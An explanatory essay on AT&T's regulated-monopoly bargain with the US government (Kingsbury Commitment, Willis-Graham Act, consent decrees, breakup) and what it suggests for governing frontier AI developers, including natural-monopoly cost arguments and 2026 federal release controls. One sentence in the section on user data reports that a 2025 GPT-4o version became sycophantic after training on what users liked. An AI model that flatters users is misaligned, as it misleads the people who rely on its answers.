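# The Bell System's regulated-monopoly bargain and Bell Labs as a model for governing AI

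## The Bell System and the idea of a regulated monopoly

The Bell System was the group of companies, led by American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), that ran most of the telephone service in the United States for much of the twentieth century. AT&T began in 1885 as a subsidiary of Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company and became the group's parent at the end of 1899. By the 1970s it was the largest company in the world, according to *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the Federal Judicial Center's history of the court case that ended the system. For most of those years the government tolerated AT&T's hold on the market rather than owning the telephone network or leaving it to open competition. In return, it controlled what AT&T charged, whom it served and, later, which other businesses it could enter. Writers on AI policy now cite that arrangement when discussing how to govern the companies that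 build the most capable AI systems.

### The parts and how they fitted together

The clearest description of the Bell System's structure is in the U.S. Department of Justice's 1974 *Complaint*, which opened the lawsuit that eventually broke the system up. Its accusations are one side's case, but the holdings and contracts it lists are ordinary corporate facts.

Local operating companies, each covering a state, a region or a large city, dealt with customers. The complaint names 23 of them. AT&T held all the voting shares in 17, between 85 and 90 percent in four more, and a minority stake in the companies serving Connecticut and Cincinnati. At the end of 1973 they served about 113 million telephones, or 82 percent of the country's total. Some 1,705 independent companies served the rest, mostly in territories of their own. The monopoly was therefore a collection of local monopolies, and AT&T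 owned the ones that served most of the country's telephones.

AT&T's Long Lines department connected the local service areas and provided interstate service. More than 90 percent of interstate calls travelled at least part of the way over Bell facilities. Western Electric, which AT&T owned outright, made the equipment. Bell Labs, which AT&T and Western Electric owned jointly, did the research and design, with a telecommunications budget of more than $500 million in 1974.

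On a call from Cleveland to San Francisco, the caller's telephone probably came from Western Electric. It belonged to Ohio Bell, since telephone companies kept ownership of the equipment they installed in homes. A pair of wires connected the telephone to an Ohio Bell central office, where a switch passed the call to the long-distance network. Long Lines carried the call west by microwave radio or coaxial cable, and Pacific Telephone's central office completed it.

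Under a "License Contract," AT&T gave each operating company the use of its patents, the results of continuing research, and advice on nearly every part of the business. In return, the operating companies paid AT&T a fixed fraction of their revenue, which helped fund the research. Supplementary agreements divided the income from interstate and foreign calls. AT&T also collected dividends from the operating companies as their main shareholder.

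Operating companies got equipment from Western Electric under a second set of agreements, the "Standard Supply Contracts". Western Electric either made what an operating company ordered or bought it from another manufacturer and inspected it. It then stocked, installed and repaired the equipment. It promised prices as low as those it gave its most favoured customers for similar goods, but this promise meant less than it might seem because there were few outside customers whose prices could serve as a comparison. Of Western Electric's $7.0 billion in sales in 1973, $6.2 billion went to the Bell System, and it typically did not sell to independent telephone companies.

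AT&T also charged more than cost for long-distance calls, city service and business lines, and used the surplus to hold down the price of local calls, rural service and home lines. Its managers argued that this could work only if AT&T had no competitors. They said a rival would target the services priced above cost, AT&T would have to cut those prices to keep its customers, and the surplus that kept local service cheap would disappear. The argument served AT&T's interests, but it had some basis, since local rates did rise after the breakup, as the Federal Judicial Center notes.

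### The basic terms

A regulated monopoly is a private firm that the state allows to serve a market alone, or nearly alone, while public authorities control its prices and conduct. Most European telephone companies, by contrast, came under state ownership. Defenders of regulated monopoly usually argue that the market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Theodore Vail, who ran AT&T from 1907, argued to his shareholders that monopoly was better for customers, because where a town had two separate telephone exchanges, a business with wide connections had to subscribe to both and pay twice.

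A common carrier is a business that must serve all comers on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. Railways were the familiar example before telephones. A firm can have this duty with or without a monopoly.

A consent decree is a court order, agreed to by the government and a defendant, that ends a lawsuit without a finding of guilt. Both large antitrust cases against AT&T ended in consent decrees. Halfway through the trial in the second case, while AT&T was still entitled to answer, Judge Harold Greene wrote that the government's evidence showed violations "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time". The parties settled before he reached a verdict.

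A regulatory bargain is an exchange in which the state protects a firm's market position and the firm accepts obligations it would not otherwise choose. The terms of AT&T's bargain were spread across several laws and settlements. Officials, legislators, judges and the company put it together over decades, often while trying to solve narrower problems.

### How the bargain built up

The main dates are these:

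- 1907: Theodore Vail returns as president of AT&T.
- 1913: AT&T heads off an antitrust suit with a letter of promises, the Kingsbury Commitment.
- 1921: Congress passes the Willis-Graham Act, which allows telephone companies to merge, with a regulator's approval, free of the antitrust laws.
- 1934: Congress creates the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and gives it charge of interstate telephone service.
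- 1949: The Department of Justice sues AT&T under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolising, and seeks to separate Western Electric from it.
- 1956: A consent decree settles that suit. AT&T keeps Western Electric but must stay within the communications business and license its patents.
- 1968: The FCC, in its Carterfone decision, strikes down AT&T's ban on connecting other makers' telephones to its network.
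- 1974: The Department of Justice sues again, this time over telephone service as well as equipment.
- 1982: AT&T agrees to give up its local operating companies.
- 1984: The separation takes effect on 1 January, and the Bell System ends.

Vail took over a company that was losing market share. Bell's basic patents had protected it from competition until 1893. Independent companies then sprang up across the country. According to Yamaguchi's study of the Bell System under Vail, *ヴェイル時代のベル・システム*, Bell's share fell to 55.5 percent in 1902 and 49.2 percent in 1907. Vail bought up independents, which drew the government's attention, and at the same time he asked for regulation.

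The management writer Peter Drucker thought that Vail did this to fend off nationalisation and because he believed in good service for its own sake, according to a summary on the history blog Jane Takes On History. Both may be true, and Vail certainly saw that regulation could take the place of competition. Mises Wire, a free-market outlet that regards his presidency as the beginning of the end of telephone competition, quotes the statement in AT&T's annual report for 1910 that aggressive competition and public control "are inconsistent with each other". The source is partisan, but the quotation fits what Vail told shareholders elsewhere. A regulator who agreed with AT&T on this point would have a reason to keep its rivals out.

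The government accepted the idea of a regulated monopoly in stages. In 1910, Congress put interstate telephone rates under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. When AT&T made its promises in 1913, the *New York Times* reported that the company had agreed to adjust to "the conditions of competition". But officials interpreted those promises loosely, and much of AT&T's later protection from competition began with their interpretations. According to the History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*, the Attorney General read the promises in 1914 as allowing rival local exchanges to combine, even under a Bell company, and a further interpretation in 1917 let AT&T buy competing independents so long as it sold as many telephone stations as it bought.

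### Four questions to ask of any such bargain

Terms that accumulated over seventy years are hard to compare directly, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each.

1. What does the state give? AT&T got permission to merge with competitors and, for decades, freedom from rivals in most of its territory.
2. What does the firm give? AT&T accepted regulated prices, service to the public at large, connections with other telephone companies, patent licences and a ban on entering other industries.
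3. Who checks? State commissions oversaw local rates. The Interstate Commerce Commission and then the FCC oversaw interstate service, while the Department of Justice and the courts handled antitrust.
4. What happens on breach? For serious complaints about AT&T's conduct towards competitors, the government's main answer was another lawsuit.

The arrangement seems weakest in how regulators could check the company's compliance and respond to a breach. Operating companies bought their equipment from a sister company, Western Electric, so a regulator who could not examine its prices could not be sure what telephone service ought to cost. Paul Walker, the commissioner who led the FCC's investigation of the telephone industry in the 1930s, asked Congress for power to approve or reject the Bell System's central policies, regulate Western Electric as a public utility, and confine the whole system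 to communications. Time's *Faults Found* reports that AT&T's president, Walter Gifford, was furious and called the investigation one-sided. His complaint had some basis, since Walker did not allow AT&T to cross-examine witnesses. According to the History of Computer Communications, AT&T then lobbied the other commissioners, and the FCC toned down Walker's draft in its final report of June 1939.

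The gap was still there more than thirty years later. In the early 1970s the FCC said it could not effectively regulate Western Electric's pricing, though before the 1956 settlement it had told the Department of Justice that it saw no need to separate Western Electric from AT&T.

The Department of Justice concluded that the 1956 decree had failed to prevent unreasonable restraints on competition, so it started a new case, filing its complaint in November 1974. Disputes over jurisdiction and evidence delayed the case for two and a half years. The trial opened in January 1981, and the local companies separated from AT&T just over nine years after the filing. Competitors could also sue AT&T for damages, but private plaintiffs could not ask for a change in its structure. MCI, a company trying to enter the long-distance market, won $1.8 billion from AT&T, though the courts later cut the award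 substantially.

### The same exchange for AI

A government might offer a similar exchange to a dominant frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day and has lasting power over price and access. Whether any developer fits that description is an open question. The state would shield the company from some competition. In return, the company would accept safety obligations (duties to test, secure, report on, delay or withhold models to prevent serious harm) and access obligations (duties to offer models or related technology to others on set terms). AT&T's history bears most directly on access, because its main obligations concerned price, service, connections and patents. None of them resembled a duty to hold back a dangerous product. The safety and access obligations could also conflict, because a developer that withholds a model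 for safety denies someone access to it.

People on both sides of today's AI debate use the Bell history. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) treats it largely as a model. It says that the telephone network became a natural monopoly and that "in exchange came obligations" to connect others and treat them equally. It says those obligations mattered later, when researchers started the internet by linking computers over telephone lines. The commentary also credits the 1956 decree with opening a closed patent portfolio. It warns that a handful of companies now control the chips, cloud computing and models on which AI applications depend, and urges governments to secure openness before that control becomes entrenched.

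Regulators and courts imposed much of the openness that Brookings admires by overriding AT&T. Until about 1968, telephone companies typically refused to connect customers' own equipment, and in 1974 the U.S. Department of Justice accused AT&T of obstructing the connection of several kinds of competing carriers. Brookings also proposes obligations for AI companies without the protection from rivals that AT&T received in return.

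In *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, Jamison (2026) draws a warning from the events of 1956. That summer, a workshop at Dartmouth College, which Claude Shannon of Bell Labs helped organize, gave artificial intelligence its name. The same year, the Department of Justice settled its cases against AT&T and IBM, placing restrictions on two of the companies closest to the new field. Jamison concedes that nobody can know whether this slowed AI, and that Bell Labs went on producing important research. He argues that officials were focused on telephones and punch-card machines and did not foresee the merger of computing with communications.

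That caution is fair, though it rests more on an analogy than on measured harm. It also applies to innovators, who Jamison says could see the future when policymakers could not. The decree kept AT&T out of the computer business, yet the Federal Judicial Center reports that AT&T's own managers did not think at the time that they had given up much.

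## Market protection: the Kingsbury Commitment and the laws that followed

On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president of AT&T, wrote to Attorney General James McReynolds with three promises about how the company would treat other telephone and telegraph companies, and the government dropped the idea of suing to break AT&T up. Popular histories often trace AT&T's protected market to this letter. People often mistakenly remember it as a deal in which AT&T accepted regulation in return for a monopoly. PYMNTS, a business news site, repeats reports that Kingsbury agreed to run the company as a public utility.

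AT&T's market protection came from decisions by states, Congress and federal agencies, most of them made after the Kingsbury Commitment. The Commitment itself was a letter that gave AT&T no exclusive right to serve anybody, and the only price it set was a ten-cent fee on certain calls. President Woodrow Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, welcomed it as a voluntary move towards competition.

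### What AT&T promised

Kingsbury's first promise was to sell AT&T's stake of about 30 percent in Western Union, the country's dominant telegraph company. AT&T had bought the shares in 1909, and Theodore Vail had become president of both companies. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* argues that AT&T gave up little in the sale, because Western Union had never competed successfully in long-distance telephony.

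George Perkins, a former partner of the banker J. P. Morgan, thought the public would lose from the end of AT&T's alliance with Western Union. In *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (1913), he credited the alliance with the night letter, a cheap overnight telegram, and with a service for sending telegrams by telephone. Morgan's bank had financed AT&T, so Perkins was not neutral, but he had read the correspondence closely.

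Accounts differ on AT&T's second promise, which concerned buying competitors. Broadband Breakfast says AT&T agreed not to buy competing telephone companies if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) objected. The Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* says AT&T pledged in 1913 to sell as many lines as it acquired. That date seems wrong, since both Broadband Breakfast and the History of Computer Communications place the equal-sale rule in 1917. The original promise was probably stricter than either version. In 1914 AT&T needed the Attorney General's permission to combine with a competing exchange, which it would hardly have needed if it could buy any competitor as long as the ICC didn't object.

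The third promise concerned long-distance calls, and here Perkins gives the conditions as they stood in the letters between AT&T and the Attorney General:

- An independent company that wanted a connection had to supply standard trunk lines from its own exchange to the toll board, or long-distance switchboard, of the nearest Bell exchange.
- Bell employees would operate the entire long-distance circuit.
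- The caller would pay Bell's regular toll, plus ten cents on any call that began on an independent's line and used Bell's lines for any part of the way.

Perkins concluded that this put the independents' long-distance business under the Bell System's control, with no government commission in charge of it. Broadband Breakfast adds that the offer covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and that Bell's subscribers could not place the same call in the other direction. AT&T also did not promise to connect its local exchanges with a rival exchange in the same town, the connection that would have mattered most to people living there.

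Before the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T already connected small companies to its system on its own terms. The commitment extended the offer of connection to companies that competed with it. AT&T's annual report for 1913, reprinted in *Selected Articles on Government Ownership of Telegraph and Telephone* (Judson, 1914), listed 8,133,017 telephone stations in the system. Independent companies with connection or sub-licence contracts operated 2,717,808 of them, or about one in three.

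Government lawyers got more than this from AT&T in a case over telephone lines in the Pacific Northwest. The case, *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, ended in a consent decree from the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon that bound AT&T and its West Coast subsidiary, Pacific Telephone. Vail and Kingsbury were also defendants. The court found, with the defendants' consent, that they had combined to monopolise interstate telephone service in the region. Pacific Telephone had bought about two-thirds of the shares of Northwestern, a long-distance competitor. The court gave Pacific Telephone 90 days to sell them to a buyer outside the Bell System, subject to the court's approval of the buyer.

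The court also ordered Pacific Telephone to connect several independents at rates and on conditions "substantially similar" to those its own customers had. In Seattle, operators had to connect long-distance callers to the company they named, and Bell's recording operator had to ask callers who had not named one. Two competing companies could each station an employee to listen to everything Bell's recording operator said. AT&T could therefore operate under equal treatment and monitoring by rivals when a court required it. Independents elsewhere in the country had Kingsbury's letter, which included a surcharge and was not backed by a court order.

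### Vail's case for a single system

Vail's slogan, "One Policy, One System, Universal Service", entered AT&T's national advertising in 1908. He used "universal service" to mean that every subscriber should be able to reach every other, not that everyone should have a cheap telephone. Such calls were often impossible at the time. Roughly 6,000 independent companies had started up after Bell's patents lapsed, and hundreds of towns had two telephone systems whose customers could not call each other.

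In AT&T's annual report for 1910, Vail used this inconvenience to argue for monopoly. Rival exchanges, he said, paid for duplicate wires, conduits and switchboards to compete for the same customers. He argued that a single company could put all that money into one network and earn steady returns, which would attract the capital to extend it further. Public regulators, rather than rivals, would keep the company in check. Under Vail, AT&T also stated that nobody could get good service for long at less than cost, including the cost of capital, and that any surplus left after steady dividends should benefit the public.

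The argument is weakest where it moves from one network to one owner. In a town with two exchanges, people needed to be able to call subscribers on the other exchange. A duty to connect would have made this possible without a merger, and AT&T's own refusals to connect were part of why divided service was such a nuisance. Vail's point about duplicate wires is harder to answer, because connecting the exchanges would not have removed the second set of poles. The strength of that point depends on whether telephone service was a natural monopoly.

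Many of Vail's opponents also believed in monopoly, so Wilson's hope of restoring competition had less support than it might seem. In Judson's outline for debaters, the cases for and against government ownership both begin from the claim that public services must be monopolies, or largely so, to be efficient. The two sides differed over who should own the monopoly. Postmaster General Albert Burleson urged Congress to take over the telephone and telegraph lines in the same month that Kingsbury wrote his letter. Perkins, who opposed the settlement from the other side, said that telephone competition made no more sense than competition in the post.

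### Where the protection came from

States and cities were the first to control entry into the telephone business. The federal government had little authority in those years over calls within a state, which made up more than 96 percent of the New York Telephone Company's traffic, according to an article by Charles Russell that Judson reprinted. A telephone company needed a city's franchise to run wires along the streets. As states set up utility commissions, many also came to require a certificate of public convenience and necessity, an official finding that the public needed the new company's service. A commission could reject a second company where an exchange already served the town. These rules protected both Bell and the independent companies in their own territories.

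In 1917 the Department of Justice relaxed the limit on acquisitions with an equal-sale rule. Companies used the rule to trade customers between regions, which often left a town with one telephone system instead of two. Both parties gained a local monopoly, so independents also had reason to take part.

On 1 August 1918, during the First World War, the Post Office took control of the Bell companies and the independents and ran them for a year. AT&T's shareholders kept their shares. AT&T proposed terms for its compensation on 4 October 1918, and Burleson issued a compensation order the next day. Many people wanted the government to keep the system. According to the History of Computer Communications, Vail secured the network's return to private hands by skilfully managing a relationship with officials that had looked cold and acrimonious. Federal control gave AT&T no new legal right, but it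 put formerly competing systems under one management, and Congress never tried public ownership of telephones again.

The Willis-Graham Act, which President Harding signed in June 1921, went further by exempting approved telephone mergers from the antitrust laws. This moved the decision on mergers from the Department of Justice to the ICC and ended what remained of Kingsbury's second promise. Broadband Breakfast reports that the ICC approved 271 of 274 requests between 1921 and 1934. Companies may not have filed requests they expected to fail, so the high approval rate does not prove that the commission was careless, but its review seems to have been a weak check on mergers.

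The Communications Act of 1934 added federal control over entry. To build or extend an interstate line, a carrier now needed a certificate from the new FCC stating that the public convenience and necessity required it. Congress also carried over the antitrust exemption for approved telephone mergers. The Act let the FCC decide whether to admit competitors, but did not itself name AT&T as the country's telephone company or forbid anyone to compete with it. In 1969, the FCC used this power to approve MCI's first long-distance route.

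Bell's share of American telephones rose over these years and then stopped rising. The 1907 figure below comes from Yamaguchi, the 1921 and 1939 figures from Broadband Breakfast, and the last from the Department of Justice's 1974 complaint.

| Year | Bell's share of telephones | Position in law |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 49 percent | No federal telephone regulation |
| 1921 | 64 percent | Willis-Graham Act passed |
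| 1939 | 83 percent | Five years after the Communications Act |
| 1973 | 82 percent | Last full year before the second big antitrust suit |

By 1939 Bell also held 98 percent of the long-distance wire. The series draws on sources that may count connected companies differently, so small differences mean little. Still, slightly less than half of the rise between 1907 and 1939 came before Congress passed Willis-Graham. The share barely moved in the four decades after 1934, while an agency controlled entry to interstate service.

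### Who made the monopoly?

Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, argues in *Unnatural Monopoly* (1994) that government created the Bell monopoly. In his view, competition was working until officials ended it with franchises, wartime control and merger approvals, none of which the economics of telephone networks required. Mises Wire draws on his work for its account of Vail's return. The Mackinac Center, a free-market institute in Michigan, also blames government barriers and holds that the emphasis on interconnection strengthened AT&T's control.

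Milton Mueller, a scholar of communications policy, gives telephone users a larger role in *Universal Service* (1997). He argues that competition between unconnected systems spread the telephone quickly because each company raced to sign up subscribers the other could not reach. But people tired of divided service, and in his account regulators more ratified than created the monopoly, since much of the public had come to want consolidation by the time they approved it.

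In *The Master Switch* (2010), the law professor Tim Wu treats the Kingsbury Commitment itself as the failure, a settlement that passed for a victory over monopoly while giving government approval to AT&T's dominance. Ajit Pai, then an FCC commissioner, made a similar criticism on its hundredth anniversary, calling it "a wolf in sheep's clothing".

The market shares suggest that government was only partly responsible for Bell's monopoly. Bell gained 15 points before 1921, which the Willis-Graham Act of that year cannot explain. Thierer could correctly reply that state barriers and the Justice Department's lenient rulings were already helping Bell by then, but so were Vail's acquisitions and his refusals to connect. The evidence that government preserved the monopoly is stronger than the evidence that it started it. AT&T kept its position through a third of a century of new technology, and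 long-distance competitors appeared once the FCC allowed them.

A government that creates a firm's monopoly can ask for a lot in return, so it matters for any later bargain whether the state did so. In 1913 the government's bargaining power came mostly from AT&T's fear of a breakup suit and public ownership, and the company gave up just enough to make both less likely. Eight years later Congress gave AT&T its largest benefit, the merger exemption, without attaching the company's largest obligations. It required only that the ICC review each deal.

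### What a government could offer an AI developer

The nearest modern equivalent to the 1934 Act's certificate would be a scarce licence to train frontier models. An agency would have to approve any training run above some threshold, and it would approve few. Holders would be protected from new domestic competitors, though not from foreign developers or from each other. The threshold would be hard to maintain. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the White House, estimates in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that any given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. A threshold that covers three companies today would therefore soon cover many smaller ones. Ball concludes that government should regulate the company as a whole, since models change too quickly to be the unit of regulation.

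Exclusive government contracts would protect a developer less. The winner would have steady revenue and perhaps sole access to some classified work, but its rivals could still sell to everyone else. Unlike AT&T's protection, a contract also has an end date, which gives officials a regular occasion to check whether the company has kept its side of the bargain.

Willis-Graham is the precedent for antitrust immunity, whose effects would depend heavily on what it covered. Ball points out that frontier developers who share safety research risk breaking antitrust law, and suggests that a third party pass the information between them. An exemption for sharing safety research would not shield any developer from competition. An exemption for mergers could create a dominant developer where none exists now, and the ICC's record of 271 approvals suggests that case-by-case review might not prevent this.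 Waivers that let companies slow development together would fall between these two exemptions in their effect on competition.

Ball's own proposal is a liability shield for AI developers. A legislature would set up a commission to license private standards bodies that showed technical competence and independence from the industry. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies. The body would certify that they met its published safety and security standards, and would audit them once a year. In exchange, developers would be protected from tort suits (civil claims for damages) over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

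A developer would lose the shield for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and the standards body could withdraw it from a developer that stopped complying. The commission would audit the private bodies and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations.

Ball bases part of the case for this on an analogy with the telephone. If someone uses the telephone to defraud thousands of people, he writes, the victims cannot sue the telephone company. He thinks AI is becoming a similar platform, with so many uses that no developer could answer for all the harm its customers might do. He also fears that without a liability shield, judges and juries with no expertise in the subject would set the first real safety standards. He concedes that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. This concession is important because telephone companies were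 protected from such lawsuits while public regulators oversaw them, whereas Ball would have several competing private bodies take over much of the regulators' role.

Standards bodies might compete for developers by going easy on them. Ball relies on the commission's audits to prevent that, so his scheme still needs a competent public agency, though a smaller one. Victims would lose a claim against the company best placed to have prevented the misuse, and a certified developer would have less reason to exceed the standard. Ball could answer that the tort system serves victims poorly, since only about half of the money it awards reaches them, but that is at least as good a reason to create a better compensation scheme as to shield developers from liability.

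As the government's side of a bargain, the liability shield has two advantages over the market protection AT&T got. Any developer that met the standard could have it, so the state would not have to pick a monopolist. Officials could also take it away from one company without breaking up a network. But developers would do little to keep the shield if courts would rarely hold them liable for misuse without it.

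### Federal control of model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government began to control the release of frontier models without any such exchange. President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and AI that set up a nominally voluntary, partly classified testing programme. Later that month Ball argued in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the order had in practice created a compulsory licence. The administration had revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest frontier model, because of security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be going only to a few American companies, at the government's request. Ball was about to join OpenAI, though he wrote that the views were his own.

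He did not dispute the dangers, but objected that nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission, including the officials who gave it. He expected the officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. Perkins had made a similar complaint about Wilson and AT&T in 1913, when he criticised a policy of "personal and private negotiation, case by case" and said that business could not rest on the personal views of each new administration. AT&T did well out of private negotiation in the following years, so unwritten rules do not always hurt the company subject to them.

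Delays in June 2026 hurt the leading developers. According to Hyperdimensional, a developer earns back a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay was expensive. Informal licensing might still favour incumbents in the long run, because a newcomer would face the same unknown test with fewer contacts in Washington. Ball proposed replacing informal licensing with private audits. The law could require certification, or the government could reward it with a liability shield or by buying only from certified companies.

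By September both companies were releasing new frontier models again. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026). Two days later OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT users would have it within days (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). We cannot tell from the releases alone whether officials had given up their informal control or had used it to approve the models.

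## Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

A second training run would be AI's equivalent of Vail's duplicate telephone wires. If one developer could serve everyone for much less than two could, a government might reasonably let it do so and regulate it. Otherwise, protecting a developer from rivals would create a monopoly that the technology does not require, and the public would need to get a lot in return.

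### The cost test

Economists test for a natural monopoly by asking whether costs are subadditive. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and two firms would produce Q1 and Q2, costs are subadditive when one firm could make the total for less:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent to answer a query, and customers make 100 billion queries a year. A single developer spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion on answers, or two cents a query. If two developers split the queries evenly, each spends $1.5 billion, or three cents a query. The extra $1 billion in total spending pays for the second training run, and it is the same however the two divide the customers.

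Competition between two identical models would also be unstable. Each developer could win customers by cutting its price towards one cent, but at that price neither would recover its training cost. One would eventually leave the market, and the other could then raise its price.

The result depends on the size of the market, the speed of imitation and the frequency of retraining. The figures below use the same one cent per query. In the imitation case, the cost of training an equally good model halves every eight months, so the second developer pays $125 million after waiting two years.

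| Case | One developer | Two developers | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion queries | $2 billion | $3 billion | 50% |
| 1 trillion queries | $11 billion | $12 billion | 9% |
| 100 billion queries, late imitator | $2 billion | $2.125 billion | 6% |
| Four years at 100 billion a year, one training run each | $5 billion | $6 billion | 20% |
| Four years at 100 billion a year, a new model every year | $8 billion | $12 billion | 50% |

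In every row, one developer can serve the market at a lower total cost than two or more, but the extra cost of having two is small when the market is large or imitation is cheap. Imitation also limits what the leader can charge. With half the market, the late imitator's average cost is 1.25 cents a query, so the leader has to earn back its $1 billion before the imitator arrives. Annual retraining makes duplication more expensive because both developers pay for it every year, but it also gives a newcomer a new chance each year to overtake the leader.

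Differentiated products can remove the cost advantage. If programmers and novelists needed separately trained models, one company training both would spend the same $3 billion as two companies training one each. Today's models fall between that case and the identical products in the table. Customers may prefer one for code and another for prose, but a single model can do both jobs.

Few real industries fit the textbook definition neatly. McNish (2026) complains in the *Vermont Law Review* that theorists have turned natural monopoly into "a unicorn" and proposes a five-part test to make the idea usable again. In *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), a primer on utility regulation, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman treats natural monopoly or oligopoly as only one of several features that can mark a business as a utility. The strict definition still matters for a bargain like AT&T's, because natural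 monopoly is the main economic reason for a government to prefer one firm to several.

### Training costs and fast followers

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made an early case for treating some AI systems as natural monopolies in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). He reasoned that training is expensive and answering queries is cheap, so the average cost of a query falls as a system gains users. He concluded that some applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are very high and network effects are strong. He conceded that software's fixed costs are modest compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid.

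A year later, the economists Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, extended the argument to the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They expected the most capable ones to tend towards natural monopoly. Their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), explains that as the cost of competing rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Spending on computation for leading models had roughly tripled each year for fifteen years. But the market was also growing, and Korinek and Vipra could not say whether it would grow faster than the cost of competing.

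They also described how a competitive market might suddenly stop being competitive. According to many observers, the leading developers' prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running their models. Digital platforms had gone through a similar period of heavy losses, after which most competitors quit and the survivors earned monopoly profits. A few AI companies had already given up a good part of their independence. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

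The fullest reply is *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib. They argue that training costs are modest compared with the size of the market. Using rough public estimates, they compare the costs of training GPT-5 ($1 billion) and answering users' queries (about $5 billion) with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. They say costs of that size do not keep competitors out.

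Goldstein and Salib also argue that competitors do not have to match the leader's spending. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a much better model. When V3 was released in late 2024, it was only slightly behind OpenAI's best model. Goldstein and Salib give two reasons to expect more such cases. First, training methods keep improving, which explains the eight-month halving in the example above. Second, performance rises slowly with computing power, and doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computation. A developer with much less computing power can therefore come fairly close to the leader.

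This does less to refute natural monopoly than the essay's title suggests, because costs in the worked example remain subadditive even when the market is huge and imitation is cheap. Goldstein and Salib nearly concede this in an example about railways. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, they write, a second line would still have been wasteful in some sense, but the waste would soon have become trivial. That is a good argument against regulating AI as a utility, even if AI meets the textbook test for natural monopoly.

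A factory can reach capacity, after which a second firm may be able to expand production more cheaply than the first. The factory comparison suits data centres better than AI models, because a developer that runs out of computing capacity can copy its trained model onto new machines without paying to train it again.

The DeepSeek figure also leaves out the research that made a cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this but answer that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. That would reproduce a 2024 model, but a company that wants to stay six months behind the leader has to keep paying for research, and those continuing costs are the ones to compare with revenue. Goldstein and Salib note that frontier developers are running at a significant loss, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth.

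A six-month lag matters more for some uses than others. An older model may be good enough for summarising emails, but a bank looking for flaws in its software before an attacker finds them may pay a great deal for the best one available. Dean Ball observes that a frontier model earns back much of its cost in the first few months, which suggests that the lead is valuable, if only briefly.

### Data from users

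Supporters of the natural-monopoly view also point to a feedback loop. A popular system collects more data from its users, its developer uses the data to improve it, and the improved system attracts more users. Narechania argued that the first product in a market gets this data before any competitor does.

Korinek and Vipra thought the loop was real but weaker than on social media. One person gains little when another joins ChatGPT, and user data was not the main source of improvement. They cited the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a laggard can benefit more from such data than the leader if the data's value falls off quickly enough. They worried more about inertia, since people tend to stay with the product they already use.

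Goldstein and Salib go further because training methods have changed since 2024. Developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. The scarce input is good problems and simulated environments, which a company can build without customers. Too much training on what users like can even do damage, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic.

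This seems right for mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is less clear for work that can be judged only in use. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model learning an electrician's job by directing a person on site, and accept that something like user data could become important there. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* suggests the same could be true of coding. A programmer who accepts, corrects or discards a model's work provides a judgement that a developer without customers would have to buy. Still, the same article notes that Google's early lead over Microsoft in search data was much larger than the gap between frontier developers and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

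### Chips, people and cloud companies

Evidence of concentration is much stronger for the inputs to AI than for the models. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) traces the supply chain from chips through cloud computing and models to applications. Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for the graphics processors used in AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured Nvidia's chips, and Samsung was the only other company that could make similarly small and powerful chips. Both manufacturers depended on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

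In cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google led the market, and customers found it hard to leave them. Some businesses said that even a 20 percent discount would not make them switch. Switching meant rewriting software, and a provider might also charge them for taking out their data.

Korinek and Vipra explain that AI researchers want to work where they can train the largest models and where other good researchers already are, so a new company has to pay extra to hire them. Goldstein and Salib cite the shortage of researchers in arguing against a government-run developer, which they think would struggle to hire in a labour market where Meta has reportedly offered $100 million pay packages. Such pay packages would also be a barrier to a private newcomer, though Goldstein and Salib do not count them as one.

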